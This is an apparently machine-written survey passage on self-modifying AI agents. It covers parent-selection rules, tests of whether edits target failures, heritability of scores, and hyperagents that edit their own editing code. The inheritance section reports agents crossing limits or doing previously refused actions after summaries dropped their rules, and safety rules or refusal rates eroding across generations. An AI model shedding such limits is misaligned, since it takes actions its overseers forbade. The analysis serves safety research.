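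*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a version's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead judges a version by the share of all tests that its clade has passed. "Clade" is the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Suppose version X solved 30 of 60 tasks, but its two children together solved 18 of 60. X's clade has then solved 48 of 120, or 40%. Version Y solved 24 of 60, but its two children together solved 38 of 60, so its clade has solved 62 of 120, or 52%. The DGM would pick X nearly twice as often as Y, while the HGM would usually pick Y.

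The HGM selects versions by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown success rates. For each version, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)), where S and F are the numbers of tests that the version's clade has passed and failed. It modifies the version with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few tests, so a little-tested version sometimes has the highest draw. The factor τ rises during the run, which narrows all the distributions and concentrates the last modifications on the most successful clades.

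The HGM also spreads its tests differently from the DGM, which tests each child on a fixed set of tasks as soon as it exists. The HGM assigns one task at a time and can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It makes a new child whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of versions in the archive, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, it will have made about 55 versions and tested them on an average of about 15 tasks each.

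Wang and colleagues tested the case for this method by measuring how well each system's estimates correlated with the best score later found among a version's descendants, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. On 60 SWE-bench tasks the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM and 0.778 for the HGM, and on Polyglot it was 0.383 and 0.626. These figures give more weight to versions with more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are much closer, at 0.406 for the DGM and 0.512 for the HGM. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because although Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the HGM's estimate, the estimate still uses results from other descendants, which do not exist when a version is new. The DGM's low correlations are good evidence that a version's own score is a weak guide to how well its descendants will do, but the results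 are weaker evidence that the HGM can spot a promising version early.

In a test with the same models and up to 800 task evaluations, the HGM raised the SWE-bench score from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the DGM reached 53.3%. On Polyglot, the HGM raised the score from 20.3% to 30.5%, while the DGM reached 27.1%. Each set had about 60 tasks, so the HGM led by two tasks on each. Its advantage in computing time is more convincing. It used 517 allocated processor-hours on SWE-bench, compared with 1,231 for the DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Part of that advantage comes from running tests and modifications in parallel rather than from better selection. In a larger experiment with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the agent had not seen during the run, its score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

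Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how good a version's best descendant will be is enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. The theorem supports judging versions by their descendants in principle, but it does not guarantee that the HGM chooses well, because the HGM can only estimate how good those descendants will be.

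*Beneath the Surface* (2026) supports this with independent evidence. It compared four groups of four parents, and in every group the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose children improved most. Existing selection rules, including the one from *Hyperagents*, picked the most productive parent less often than chance on general tasks but more often than chance on coding tasks. Four groups is a very small sample, and the children of a high-scoring parent have less room to improve. Still, the result fits the idea that a test score is a better indicator of an agent's ability to modify itself when the test also involves code.

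### Choosing parents that differ

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) treats solving tasks that similar versions fail as another sign of promise. Its system, GEA, records which tasks each version solves as a row of ones and zeros. A version's novelty is the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between its row and those of its four nearest neighbours. GEA multiplies each version's score by the square root of its novelty and picks the two versions with the highest results as parents. A version with a score of 0.40 and a novelty of 0.09 gets 0.12 and ranks above one with a score of 0.50 and a novelty of 0.04, which gets 0.10.

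The DGM's discount for existing children depends only on how many working children a version has, although its developers call it a "novelty bonus". GEA measures differences in what versions can do, but it always selects the top two, so a version far down the ranking has no chance unless the ranking changes.

GEA also lets parents learn from one another. Each parent sees the other's earlier code changes, a record of a task it failed and the result. In a DGM archive, a useful tool stays in the lineage where it first appeared unless another lineage develops it independently. Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools that appeared in their SWE-bench runs. The best GEA version had eight of them. The best DGM version had five, and the four it lacked had appeared in other branches of its archive.

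With newer Claude models and about the same number of versions, GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the DGM. The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. Weng and colleagues describe testing on either 60 or 500 tasks, and 71.0% matches 355 out of 500, while 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 but no whole number out of 500. GEA also changed both how parents were chosen and what information they received, so the comparison does not isolate the selection rule's contribution.

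### Using the whole population

Yan and colleagues' population-centred evolution (PCE) keeps GEA's selection rule and changes only the information used for editing. For each failed task, a language model compares the records of all versions that attempted it. It reports how often each outcome occurred, what seems to separate success from failure and which files to inspect. On one SWE-bench task, for example, 10 of 17 attempts had ended without changing the code. The comparison led to a child version that checked for an empty answer and tried to repair it before finishing.

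Versions that never become parents can therefore still influence later ones. This matters because a population often solves more tasks than any single member. On Polyglot, GEA's versions together solved all 60 tasks used during evolution, but its best version scored an average of 14.4 points lower over three runs. With PCE, the gap was 0.6 points. On SWE-bench, the gap was 14.2 points with GEA and 10.0 with PCE, over two runs of each method.

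The Polyglot runs also provide some of the clearest evidence for keeping weaker versions. The largest gains in the three PCE runs came from parents that solved 42, 37 and 41 of the 60 tasks, all below the median of their population at the time. Their children solved 17, 19 and 18 more, for totals of 59, 56 and 59, so they did more than catch up with an average version. In each of two runs, one early version that solved 42 or 43 tasks was a parent of most later children, and several of the best versions descended directly from it.

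GEA's novelty measure may explain why the outer loop kept selecting such a version. When the leading versions solve nearly every task, their records are almost alike and their novelty falls towards zero. If a version solves all 60 tasks and its nearest neighbours solve 57, its novelty is about 0.025 and its result is 0.16. A version that solves only 42, with neighbours that solve all 60, has a novelty of about 0.16 and a result of 0.28. Weng and colleagues intended novelty as a mild influence, but it can outweigh a large difference in score once the leaders become similar. A discount for versions that already have children could interrupt this pattern, but GEA does not have one.

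The *Mendel Gödel Machine*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), offers a similar comparison. It keeps the HGM's way of choosing parents but lets the editor compare several attempts, either by one agent on different tasks or by different agents on the same task. The results of the four comparisons are as follows:

| Systems compared | Main differences | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGM and DGM | Choice of parents and timing of tests | 56.7% and 53.3% | 30.5% and 27.1% |
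| GEA and DGM | Choice of parents and information for editing | 71.0% and 56.7% | 88.3% and 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine and HGM | Information for editing and choice of test tasks | 78.3% and 73.3% | 93.2% and 77.9% |
| PCE and GEA | Information for editing | 72.1% and 68.9% | 96.7% and 90.8% |

Models and task sets differ between rows, so only the two systems within a row are comparable. The table does not show which selection rule is best, because no row changes only the choice of parents, but it does show that a system can improve considerably while its rule for choosing parents stays the same. The amount of information given to the editor does not explain PCE's advantage. When Yan and colleagues gave the editor a separate summary of every version's attempt, the best Polyglot version solved 93.3% of the 60 tasks, compared with between 98.3% and 100% when they gave the editor findings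 from comparing the attempts.

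## Variation: whether changes are aimed at the faults that prompt them

Yan and colleagues' editor produced better children when it read comparisons of failed attempts, which suggests that self-modifying agents find and fix their faults. But scores could rise whether the editor aims its changes at the faults it reads about or makes changes of mixed quality that have little to do with them, while selection keeps the good ones. Biologists faced the same question about bacteria in the 1940s.

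### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a bacterial culture, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells die. It often turns cloudy again because a few resistant cells have survived and multiplied. Either contact with the virus made those cells resistant, or they had mutated earlier and the virus merely killed the rest. Testing the survivors does not show which happened, because their descendants are resistant in both cases.

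Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, determined whether exposure to a virus causes resistance in bacteria by counting the survivors. They grew many small cultures of *Escherichia coli*, each from 50 to 500 cells, and then exposed them to the virus. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, and the number of survivors should differ between cultures only by luck, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations happen during growth, the number of survivors also depends on when they happen. A cell that mutates ten doublings before the end leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates two doublings before the end leaves four. Most cultures should then contain few resistant cells, and a rare one should contain a great many.

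In one experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no virus-resistant bacteria and four had more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the counting method had not caused the spread between cultures. The mutations had arisen before the bacteria were exposed to the virus.

Luria and Delbrück concluded that mutations for virus resistance arise independently of exposure to the virus, but Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that the claim covered only one bacterium and one virus. About half of all bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which can give them resistance to a virus they have encountered, but the strain in the experiment lacked a working one. Whether variation responds to the conditions that select it therefore has to be tested case by case.

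### Blind variation

The psychologist Donald Campbell applied a similar idea to thinking. According to his 1960 theory, creativity requires blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will work and keep the ones that do. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by how likely the thinker is to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. An idea is blinder when the thinker knew less about its usefulness, but it need not be senseless or completely random.

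Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch an artist makes changes the standard for judging the next, so successive sketches do not compete as members of one generation. This objection is weaker for an archive of agents, because the same evaluator usually scores every version.

An agent that reads the log of its own failure can make a reasonable diagnosis and still lack foresight in Simonton's sense. Foresight also requires the agent to know, at least roughly, whether its change will work.

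### Randomly chosen failures in the DGM's logs

Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* adapts the reasoning of the fluctuation test to the DGM, whose outer loop usually picks one of the parent's failures at random for diagnosis. Suppose a child solves 5 of the 50 tasks that its parent failed. If the choice of failure made no difference to the edit, the chosen task had a 10% chance of being among those five. The chance should be higher if the edit was aimed at that task.

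Rong He measures three things for each edit:

- **Directedness** is the child's result on the chosen task (1 if solved, 0 if not) minus the share of the parent's other failures that it solves.
- **Category-level spread** is the share it solves of the other failures in the chosen task's category, minus the share it solves of failures in other categories.
- **Net score change** is the number of failures repaired minus the number of correct answers broken, divided by the number of tasks.

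In a hypothetical case, a parent fails 40 of 60 tasks. The child solves the chosen task, 3 of the 9 other failures in the same category and 1 of the 30 failures elsewhere, but it breaks 3 tasks the parent had solved. Directedness is 1 − 4/39, or 0.90. Spread is 3/9 − 1/30, or 0.30. The net score change is (5 − 3)/60, or about 3 percentage points. A single edit is weak evidence, so Rong He averages over many.

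The public logs cover six DGM runs, including those without an archive and those in which the starting agent did all the editing. In 145 edits, the outer loop chose a task the parent had failed, and the edit produced a working child that was tested on that task. These children solved 12 of the chosen tasks (8.3%), while 16.4 would be expected if the choice had made no difference. They solved 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points, so the logs show no sign that the edits were aimed at the chosen tasks. The test would probably have detected a large effect, since it had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 points and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6.

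Edits might still have targeted something broader than the failed task, such as its programming language. On Polyglot, children repaired other failures in the same language 6.0 points more often than failures in other languages, but a gap of 5.4 points would be expected by chance. Grouping SWE-bench tasks by project showed no effect either.

This is partly because the DGM's design calls for general improvements and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. In one run, three failures from two projects each led to a proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

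On SWE-bench, the outer loop sometimes gives the editor a general problem instead of a task, such as the agent finishing without changing any code. Of the 25 attempts with that assignment, 8 produced a working child that reduced the problem, compared with 22 of the 101 attempts without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Every working child with the assignment and at least 50 test results had the problem less often than its parent, but this leaves out the attempts that produced no such child.

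### Rising scores without aimed edits

A typical DGM edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6 of the 58 SWE-bench tasks that had results from both before and after the edit. The average score change over 39 edits was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the true average could be zero or slightly positive.

The run without an archive gives another estimate, because it did not select by score. In 80 iterations, its score never rose more than 3.3 points above where it started. Rong He calculates that an average gain of more than about half a point per working edit would be hard to reconcile with that result.

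To find out whether selection could produce the DGM's results from such edits, Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose average effect was exactly zero. The simulation used the DGM's rules for choosing parents and took the spread of effects, the share of working children and the test noise from the logs. The results were close to the real ones:

| SWE-bench run | Best score in the simulations (median) | Best score observed |
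|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Starting agent edits every version | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| No archive | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The real effects of edits in the full run had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so a lineage could climb from 20% to 50% through about five edits, each one standard deviation better than average. When edits have zero average effect, the transmission term in the Price equation is zero, and selection accounts for the whole rise in the population's average.

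The simulations show that selection among unaimed edits could have produced the results of these runs, but they don't establish that it did. Their parameters come from the same runs they reproduce, and their outcomes vary widely, with 90% of the simulated full runs having a best score between 0.37 and 0.65. A small average improvement per edit would also fit the results.

### Working children and self-editing

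Zhang and colleagues attributed self-editing's advantage over a fixed editor to improvements that build on one another. If so, better agents should make better edits, but Rong He found no evidence of this in the logs. Edits by high-scoring parents did not raise the score more than edits by low-scoring ones.

Self-editing and the fixed editor differ mainly in how often an edit produces a working child. On SWE-bench, agents that edited themselves succeeded in 43% of attempts in the first half of the run and 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's success rate fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% with self-editing and 23% with the fixed editor. A possible reason, which Rong He does not test, is that the starting agent could only overwrite whole files, which became riskier as its descendants' code grew. Self-editing may therefore have helped the DGM by giving selection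 more candidates, even if they were no better on average. This benefit is limited, because a success rate that starts at 43% can rise by at most a factor of 2.3.

### Useful edits without directedness

A well-chosen edit can still have no directedness. For example, if a broken file editor causes every failure, repairing it helps the chosen task no more than the others. Even when a diagnosis is correct, the task can still fail because of a second fault that the edit doesn't fix.

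Rong He's model of repairs helps in judging how much this matters. Suppose that each failure has one cause, that a share u of failures have causes no edit can reach, and that the rest divide equally among k causes that an edit can remove. An editor that reads about a removable cause identifies it with probability a, and otherwise removes one of the k causes at random. Removing a cause fixes each of its failures with probability s, and any edit fixes any failure by luck with probability r. With these equal shares, the model's formula for expected directedness reduces to

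D = (1 − r) × a × s × (1 − u) × (1 − 1/k)

Directedness is zero if edits can remove only one cause of failure, because the editor removes that cause no matter which failure it reads about. It is also zero if edits cannot remove any of the causes.

In the DGM's SWE-bench run, about 17% of an agent's failures were recognisably connected to the scaffold, such as an empty answer. If edits could fix only these failures, the failures had two causes and r were 0.1, an editor that always found and fixed the right cause would have a directedness of just under 8 points. An editor that succeeded 70% of the time at finding the cause, and 70% of the time at fixing it, would have less than 4, which the test would often miss. These figures are only illustrative, because edits may be able to fix other failures too. Still, the logs are stronger evidence against precise repair of individual failures than against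 useful diagnosis in general.

### Experiments with relevant and irrelevant feedback

Rong He could use only existing edits from the DGM. In two further studies, small open models revised their own instructions or code, which made it possible to control what the models saw when making changes.

In the first study, the model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions using a short set of instructions, then rewrote the instructions after reading one failure and the correct answer. With the new instructions, it solved that question in 14 of 27 cases, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. The edits were clearly aimed at the failures that prompted them, but they lowered the overall score by an average of 19 points. Each edit fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, often because the model had rewritten a line that controlled the length and format of answers. About half of the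 loss disappeared when Rong He allowed longer answers and other formats.

The results improved when Rong He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Several failures now had the same removable cause, and the average edit gained 5.4 points. But the editor did not always recognise the cause. Another planted rule required counts to be written in words, so the agent wrote "five" where the correct answer was "5". None of the 12 edits prompted by such failures removed the rule's effect. In six of them, the editor wrote that the agent had failed to follow the rule, when the agent had followed it exactly.

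The second study tested each chosen failure with three kinds of feedback. The table shows how often the edit repaired it when the editor could change only one section of the instructions or code:

| Failure given to the editor | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen failure | 69% | 35% | 56% |
| Another from the same category | 41% | 32% | 54% |
| One from a different category | 31% | 29% | 17% |

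With edits of the whole text included, reading the chosen failure instead of another from its category raised repair by 20 points for Qwen3-4B. The 7-point gain for Phi-4-mini, a model of similar size, was not statistically significant. The tool-using agent answered questions about a shop by writing programs, and failures in the same category often came from the same bug. Another failure from that category was therefore about as informative as the chosen one, as the model of repairs predicts when failures share a cause.

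Repairing the chosen failure did not reliably raise the score on questions that the editor had never seen. Qwen3-4B's scores on those questions rose by 2 to 4 points when the instructions contained the rounding rule, and fell slightly when they did not. Without planted faults, the tool-using agent still made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents, and edits addressing these raised its score on new questions by 9.8 points. Rong He had restricted these edits to the relevant part of the code, using knowledge that an ordinary editor would not have. The studies suggest that shared, repairable causes matter a great deal, but none of the studies varied those causes independently of everything else.

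### Wrong feedback and missing feedback

Another way to test whether changes are aimed at faults is to give the editor false information. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts after comparing its answers with a set of correct ones. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones. Performance did not fall significantly on any of three sets of problems, although the experiment could have missed small or moderate losses. Melcer and colleagues think most of the improvement came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step.

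One of the best prompts included the false claim that puzzles about liars always have a definite answer. The claim helped because the model had been answering "unknown" too often.

Mitra and Saluja (2026), in *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, compared notes written with and without access to an agent's failures. A larger model wrote the notes for a small customer-service agent, tested them and kept the ones that scored better. The agent made 70.3% of decisions correctly without notes, 76.8% with notes from a writer that never saw its failures, and 80.9% with notes from a writer that did. Testing and selecting notes without seeing the failures therefore produced about 60% of the gain. Both writers had been told the rules the agent should follow, so the experiment tested how well they could explain known rules rather than whether they could discover faults. In full customer conversations,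 the notes based on failures brought no demonstrable improvement.

A history of past edits may help more than a history of failed tasks. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MetaShare*, gave editors short descriptions of earlier changes and how much each had raised or lowered the score. As a control, they used text of the same length in which the failed changes no longer matched their outcomes. They attribute the system's gains to the correct match between change and outcome, and knowing this match would make later variation less blind.

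Newer editors also seem able to predict some of the effects of their changes. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an editor running on GPT-5.4 predict which of 89 tasks each round of changes would fix. Its predictions were right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. Part of that advantage may come from knowing which tasks the agent was failing, since the agent already solved about 70% of them and a task it always solves cannot be fixed. A comparison with random guesses among the failures would be fairer and closer to Rong He's test.

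### Screening for regressions

The editor in Lin and colleagues' system was much worse at predicting damage, anticipating only about one in nine of the tasks that its changes broke. Similarly, *Harness-R1* (2026) reports that strong models write reasonable-looking edits but must run the changed agent to determine whether the edits help. It addresses this by training the editor on the measured results of its edits.

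A simpler remedy is regression screening, which tests each child on tasks the parent could already do and rejects it if it fails too many. Rong He allowed up to three attempts per edit and kept the first child that scored at least as well as its parent on a separate set of questions. With Phi-4-mini, this reduced the share of correct answers that edits broke from 14.0% to 9.6% when the editor rewrote everything, and from 15.0% to 7.9% when it chose one section to change. With Qwen3-4B, most of the benefit came from choosing the right section. Screening is a form of selection, so it improves the agents that survive without improving the editor.

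Screening edits can have a large effect over several rounds. In a *CoTrace* (2026) experiment with a small model, the success rate fell from 26.7% to zero after five rounds of unscreened edits. With a rule that kept only changes that had proved beneficial, it stayed between 23% and 29%, so the rule prevented a collapse but produced little improvement.

Screening edits one at a time can still miss losses that are each too small to trigger a rejection. In *HarnessX* (2026), an agent's success rate on 55 SWE-bench tasks rose to 63.6% by the third round and fell to 50.9% by the fifth, a loss of seven tasks. Several similar edits had each passed the check but together did visible harm.

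Developers can also make edits less narrow by basing each one on several failures. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) reports that final success was 8 percentage points lower when each edit responded to only one failure, a difference of only four of 50 tasks. The editor in *Harness-S* (2026) works on causes that at least two failed tasks share, then tests the change on those tasks and on up to ten that the agent had already solved.

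Even a carefully screened edit may help less than giving the unchanged agent more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated editing with letting an unchanged agent try each task five times. On a set of command-line tasks, with tests available to identify correct answers, the repeated attempts solved 82.0% on average across three models. The edited agents solved 69.7% with one attempt and 79.0% with the best of five. Editing did better in long games with unfamiliar rules, where it scored 80% higher than repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold on one benchmark and 11% higher on another. Those games give detailed feedback throughout play, so an editor has more information than a list of passed and failed tasks would provide.

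## Inheritance: what passes from one version to the next

A repair helps later versions only if they keep it. A new version usually starts as a complete copy of its parent's files, and computers copy files almost without error, so most losses happen in the editing that follows, when a language model rewrites a passage, condenses a set of notes or removes a function that seems unnecessary.

### Channels of inheritance

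What a child receives depends on what the outer loop stores as a version. In *DuplexAgent-RSI* (2026), which improves a voice agent, a version consists of instructions, configuration settings, replacement code and a manifest that lists these files. Other systems also pass on memory or newly trained weights.

| Channel | What the child receives | What editing can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The parent's program with the latest changes | Functions that the editor rewrites or removes |
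| Tools | Code for each tool and a description of its use | The tool, or the match between tool and description |
| Instructions | Prompts and standing rules | Rules and details, when the editor rewrites the whole text |
| Memory | Notes and records of past work | Whatever a summary leaves out |
| Weights | The same model, or a retrained copy | Abilities unrelated to the new training |

Code seems to survive editing best. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much of a document models preserve while working on it. A model made a change, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, and was then told to reverse it, which should restore the original exactly. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models had preserved at least 98% of the content of Python files. Across all 52 types of document,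 including recipes and fiction, the best model preserved 80.9% and the average model about half.

An agent's instructions are therefore probably at more risk than its code. Selection also protects code, because a child with a missing function often crashes and never enters the archive, whereas a child missing a sentence from its instructions runs normally.

Tools pass on as code, but the model also needs a description of when to use them, and a child can inherit one without the other. The goals, rules and actions in Robol and Giorgini's prototype depended on one another in a similar way, and the prototype was weak at carrying successful behaviours forward.

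#### Rewriting instructions and notes

Whether a child inherits a line unchanged can depend on the rest of its parent's instructions. In the first of Rong He's experiments in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, two parents had an identical line about the length and format of answers. When the instructions also contained planted faulty rules, the editor mostly changed the rule it had picked out as the likely fault, and 24 of 28 children kept the line word for word. When there was no faulty rule to change, the editor usually rewrote everything, and only 9 of 27 children kept the line. Those 9 lost an average of 4.9 points, while the other 18 lost an average of 26.0. Losing the line may not have caused the difference, because the two groups' instructions also differed in other ways.

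An agent can lose most of its accumulated notes in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the DGM's developers) describes an agent that rewrote its entire collection of notes at every step. At step 60 the notes contained 18,282 tokens, or word fragments, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later they contained 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. The paper's remedy is to store each lesson as a separate item and have ordinary code, instead of a language model, merge new items with old ones.

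Agents also shorten their records to fit the limited amount of text a model can read at once, a step known as compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that agents performed actions they had earlier refused because the summary had dropped the rule against them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared two kinds of summary across five models. Agents crossed their limits in 87% of cases when the summary omitted those limits, and never when it kept them. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% does not measure how often summaries lose them. Both studies followed agents through long tasks instead of across versions, but a child that inherits a summary of its parent's notes faces the same problem and can inherit a changed goal in this way.

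#### Writing experience into weights

Most systems in this field do not change the foundation model, so every version has the same weights. Some researchers are trying to store experience in the weights. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model reads a series of texts, updates its weights after each one and later answers from the weights alone. The weights then contain the whole history, but a developer cannot search them for a particular lesson or delete it like a line of text.

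New training can also damage what a model already knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Gao and colleagues describe the main aim of lifelong learning as a balance between keeping old knowledge and acquiring new. *Cortex* (2026) turns this into a test in which the updated model should do as well without a piece of text as it did before the update when given that text, and should do no worse at anything else.

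### The inheritance of acquired changes

Self-modifying agents routinely pass on changes they acquire while working. If an agent writes a tool during one task and the outer loop later copies the agent, the copy has the tool. Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In most animals, what an individual learns does not enter its genes. If a rat learns its way through a maze, its pups still have to learn the maze for themselves. Biology has some exceptions, including CRISPR-Cas systems, with which bacteria store pieces of a virus's DNA in their own and pass them to their descendants.

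The DGM is only partly Lamarckian. A parent does not change, because it edits a copy of itself. The parent's experience shapes the child's code, but what the parent learned during its tasks is lost unless the edit records it. An agent that writes to a lasting memory file passes on more of what it learned.

Passing on acquired changes can speed up adaptation considerably, as it did in Lo and Zhao's simulation, but mistakes are passed on just as easily. The planted rule about writing numbers in words mostly survived even when Rong He let the editor change almost any rule, and only one of 11 children was unaffected by it.

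A child can also inherit from versions other than its parent, as in GEA, so it may resemble a distant relative more closely than a family tree would suggest.

### Measuring heritability

To measure how strongly a trait passes on, biologists plot each offspring's value against its parent's and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is

b = Cov(parent, child) / Var(parent)

where Var(parent) is the variance of the parents' values. When each child has one parent, a slope of 1 means that differences between parents reappear in full among their children, and a slope of 0 means that none of the difference does.

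Rong He found a slope of 0.65 for children's scores against their parents' scores in the main DGM run on SWE-bench. If one parent scores 40% and another 30%, the first parent's children should score 6.5 points higher on average than the second's. This does not mean that a child keeps 65% of its parent's score, since the children in this example could average 41% and 34.5%, both higher than their parents' scores.

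The figure probably understates how much children inherit. The DGM evaluated each version only once, so some parents scored well by luck, which their children did not inherit. In a related calculation, Rong He reduced this problem by measuring the parent's quality on half of the tasks and the change from parent to child on the other half. For each extra point of parental quality, the change was 0.15 points lower, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.85 for the child's score. The confidence interval for this slope runs from 0.65 to 1.02, so it includes perfect inheritance, a slope of 1.

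The slope also depends on how much the parents differ. In the DGM run without an archive, every version scored close to 20%, and most of the differences were probably noise. The slope there would be near zero even if the children had copied their parents' code just as faithfully.

A trait can decline even when it is perfectly heritable. In the earlier example of the Price equation, every child's rate of refusing harmful requests was 0.02 lower than its parent's. The slope is 1 because the differences between parents reappear in full among their children, but refusals still become rarer in every generation. A developer who wants to detect this decline has to measure refusals in both parents and children, since a slope for test scores gives no information about refusals.

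### How small losses add up

Suppose an agent's instructions contain the rule "ask before deleting a file", and each edit has a 99% chance of preserving it. No task in the evaluator depends on the rule, so losing it does not affect a version's score. The chance that the rule survives 80 successive edits is 0.99^80, or about 45%.

| Chance of surviving one edit | After 10 edits | After 80 edits |
|---|---|---|
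| 99.9% | 99% | 92% |
| 99% | 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 2% |

This calculation assumes that every edit carries the same 1% risk, whatever happened in earlier edits, and that no later edit restores the rule. If the rule raised the score, versions without it would tend to have fewer children, so selection would help preserve the rule.

The DGM ran for 80 iterations, but its lineages were shorter than 80 edits because the outer loop often branched from older versions and many attempts failed. Its archive keeps old versions, so a rule that one lineage has lost may still exist elsewhere in the archive. But if the rule does not affect the score, having it does not make the outer loop more likely to select those versions.

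#### When the risks are not independent

Real edits differ in how risky they are. Suppose that in half of all lineages the editor never drops the rule, while in the other half it drops the rule in 2% of edits. The average risk at the first edit is still 1%, but 60% of lineages keep the rule after 80 edits, compared with 45% if every edit carried a 1% risk. Lineages with the riskier editor tend to lose the rule early, so those that still have it are mostly the ones whose editor never drops it.

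Something similar may have happened in the document experiments by Laban and colleagues. The best model scored 80.9% after 20 edits, an average of 98.9% per edit, which is close to the figure in the example. But the rate of loss slowed over time. GPT-5.4 kept about 72% of the content after 20 edits and nearly 60% after 100, when a constant rate would have left less than 20%. Perhaps the content that was hardest to preserve disappeared first. These percentages measure similarity between whole documents, so they are only a rough guide to the survival of one rule. The edits also reorganised documents more thoroughly than most edits to an agent would. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably copy more accurately.

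Losses can also come in bursts. About 80% of the damage came from round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points, while many other round trips did almost no damage. If an agent has 100 rules and each edit carries an independent 1% risk of losing each remaining rule, nearly every lineage will have roughly 45 left after 80 edits. If the same average loss comes in bursts, some lineages might keep all 100 rules and others none. A developer who inspected only one lineage could then be badly misled about the rest.

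Stronger models mostly altered content instead of deleting it. This makes losses harder to notice, because the document stays about the same length and a changed rule may still look reasonable.

Checks on single edits can miss small losses, as they did in *HarnessX*, so one safeguard is to compare each version with the original as well as with its parent. *Cortex* always compares against the original model when testing abilities that an update was not meant to change, so small losses are not hidden by being spread over many updates.

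#### Better editing tools

Editing only the necessary lines should also reduce losses, because the other lines stay unchanged. Models with tools do not always edit this way. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the models did about 6 points worse on average than without tools. They wrote out files more often than they changed them with a program. The scaffold was basic, and a better one might encourage more small edits.

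The DGM's best version on SWE-bench had acquired a tool for replacing individual passages. Its descendants could inherit the tool and use it to preserve more of their own code, so a heritable change can make later inheritance more reliable. Rong He compares the higher share of working children among self-editing agents to the evolution of mutational robustness, in which organisms come to tolerate mutations better.

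### Inheriting the editing procedure

A child can inherit its parent's ability to edit. In the DGM it does so only partly, because the prompt for o1's diagnosis lies outside the agent and no version can improve it.

In the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues divide the work between a task agent, which solves the evaluator's tasks, and a meta agent, which modifies agents. A fixed meta agent limits what the system can become. A second meta agent could improve the first, but the second would then need a third to improve it, and so on without end. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by putting both agents in one Python program, called a hyperagent. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including its own code.

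For example, a meta agent might improve itself in these steps:

1. The outer loop picks version A, and A's meta agent starts work on a copy of A.
2. The meta agent adds a step to its own code in the copy. From now on, it will read past test results before making changes. The copy becomes version B.
3. The evaluator tests B's task agent. The new step has no effect on the score, because the task agent does not use it.
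4. The outer loop later picks B as a parent. B's meta agent reads the past results and makes a better edit than A's would have made.

A better meta agent spreads because it produces children that score well and inherit it, even though it does not raise its own version's score. The foundation model, the evaluator and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents remain outside the program.

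#### What the hyperagents learned

The first task agent made a single call to the model. The first meta agent received a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, along with the location of past results and the number of iterations left. The researchers never asked for better ways to make improvements, but the hyperagents developed several. They added code that tracked scores across versions, detected when nearly all answers were the same, and recommended more cautious changes towards the end of a run.

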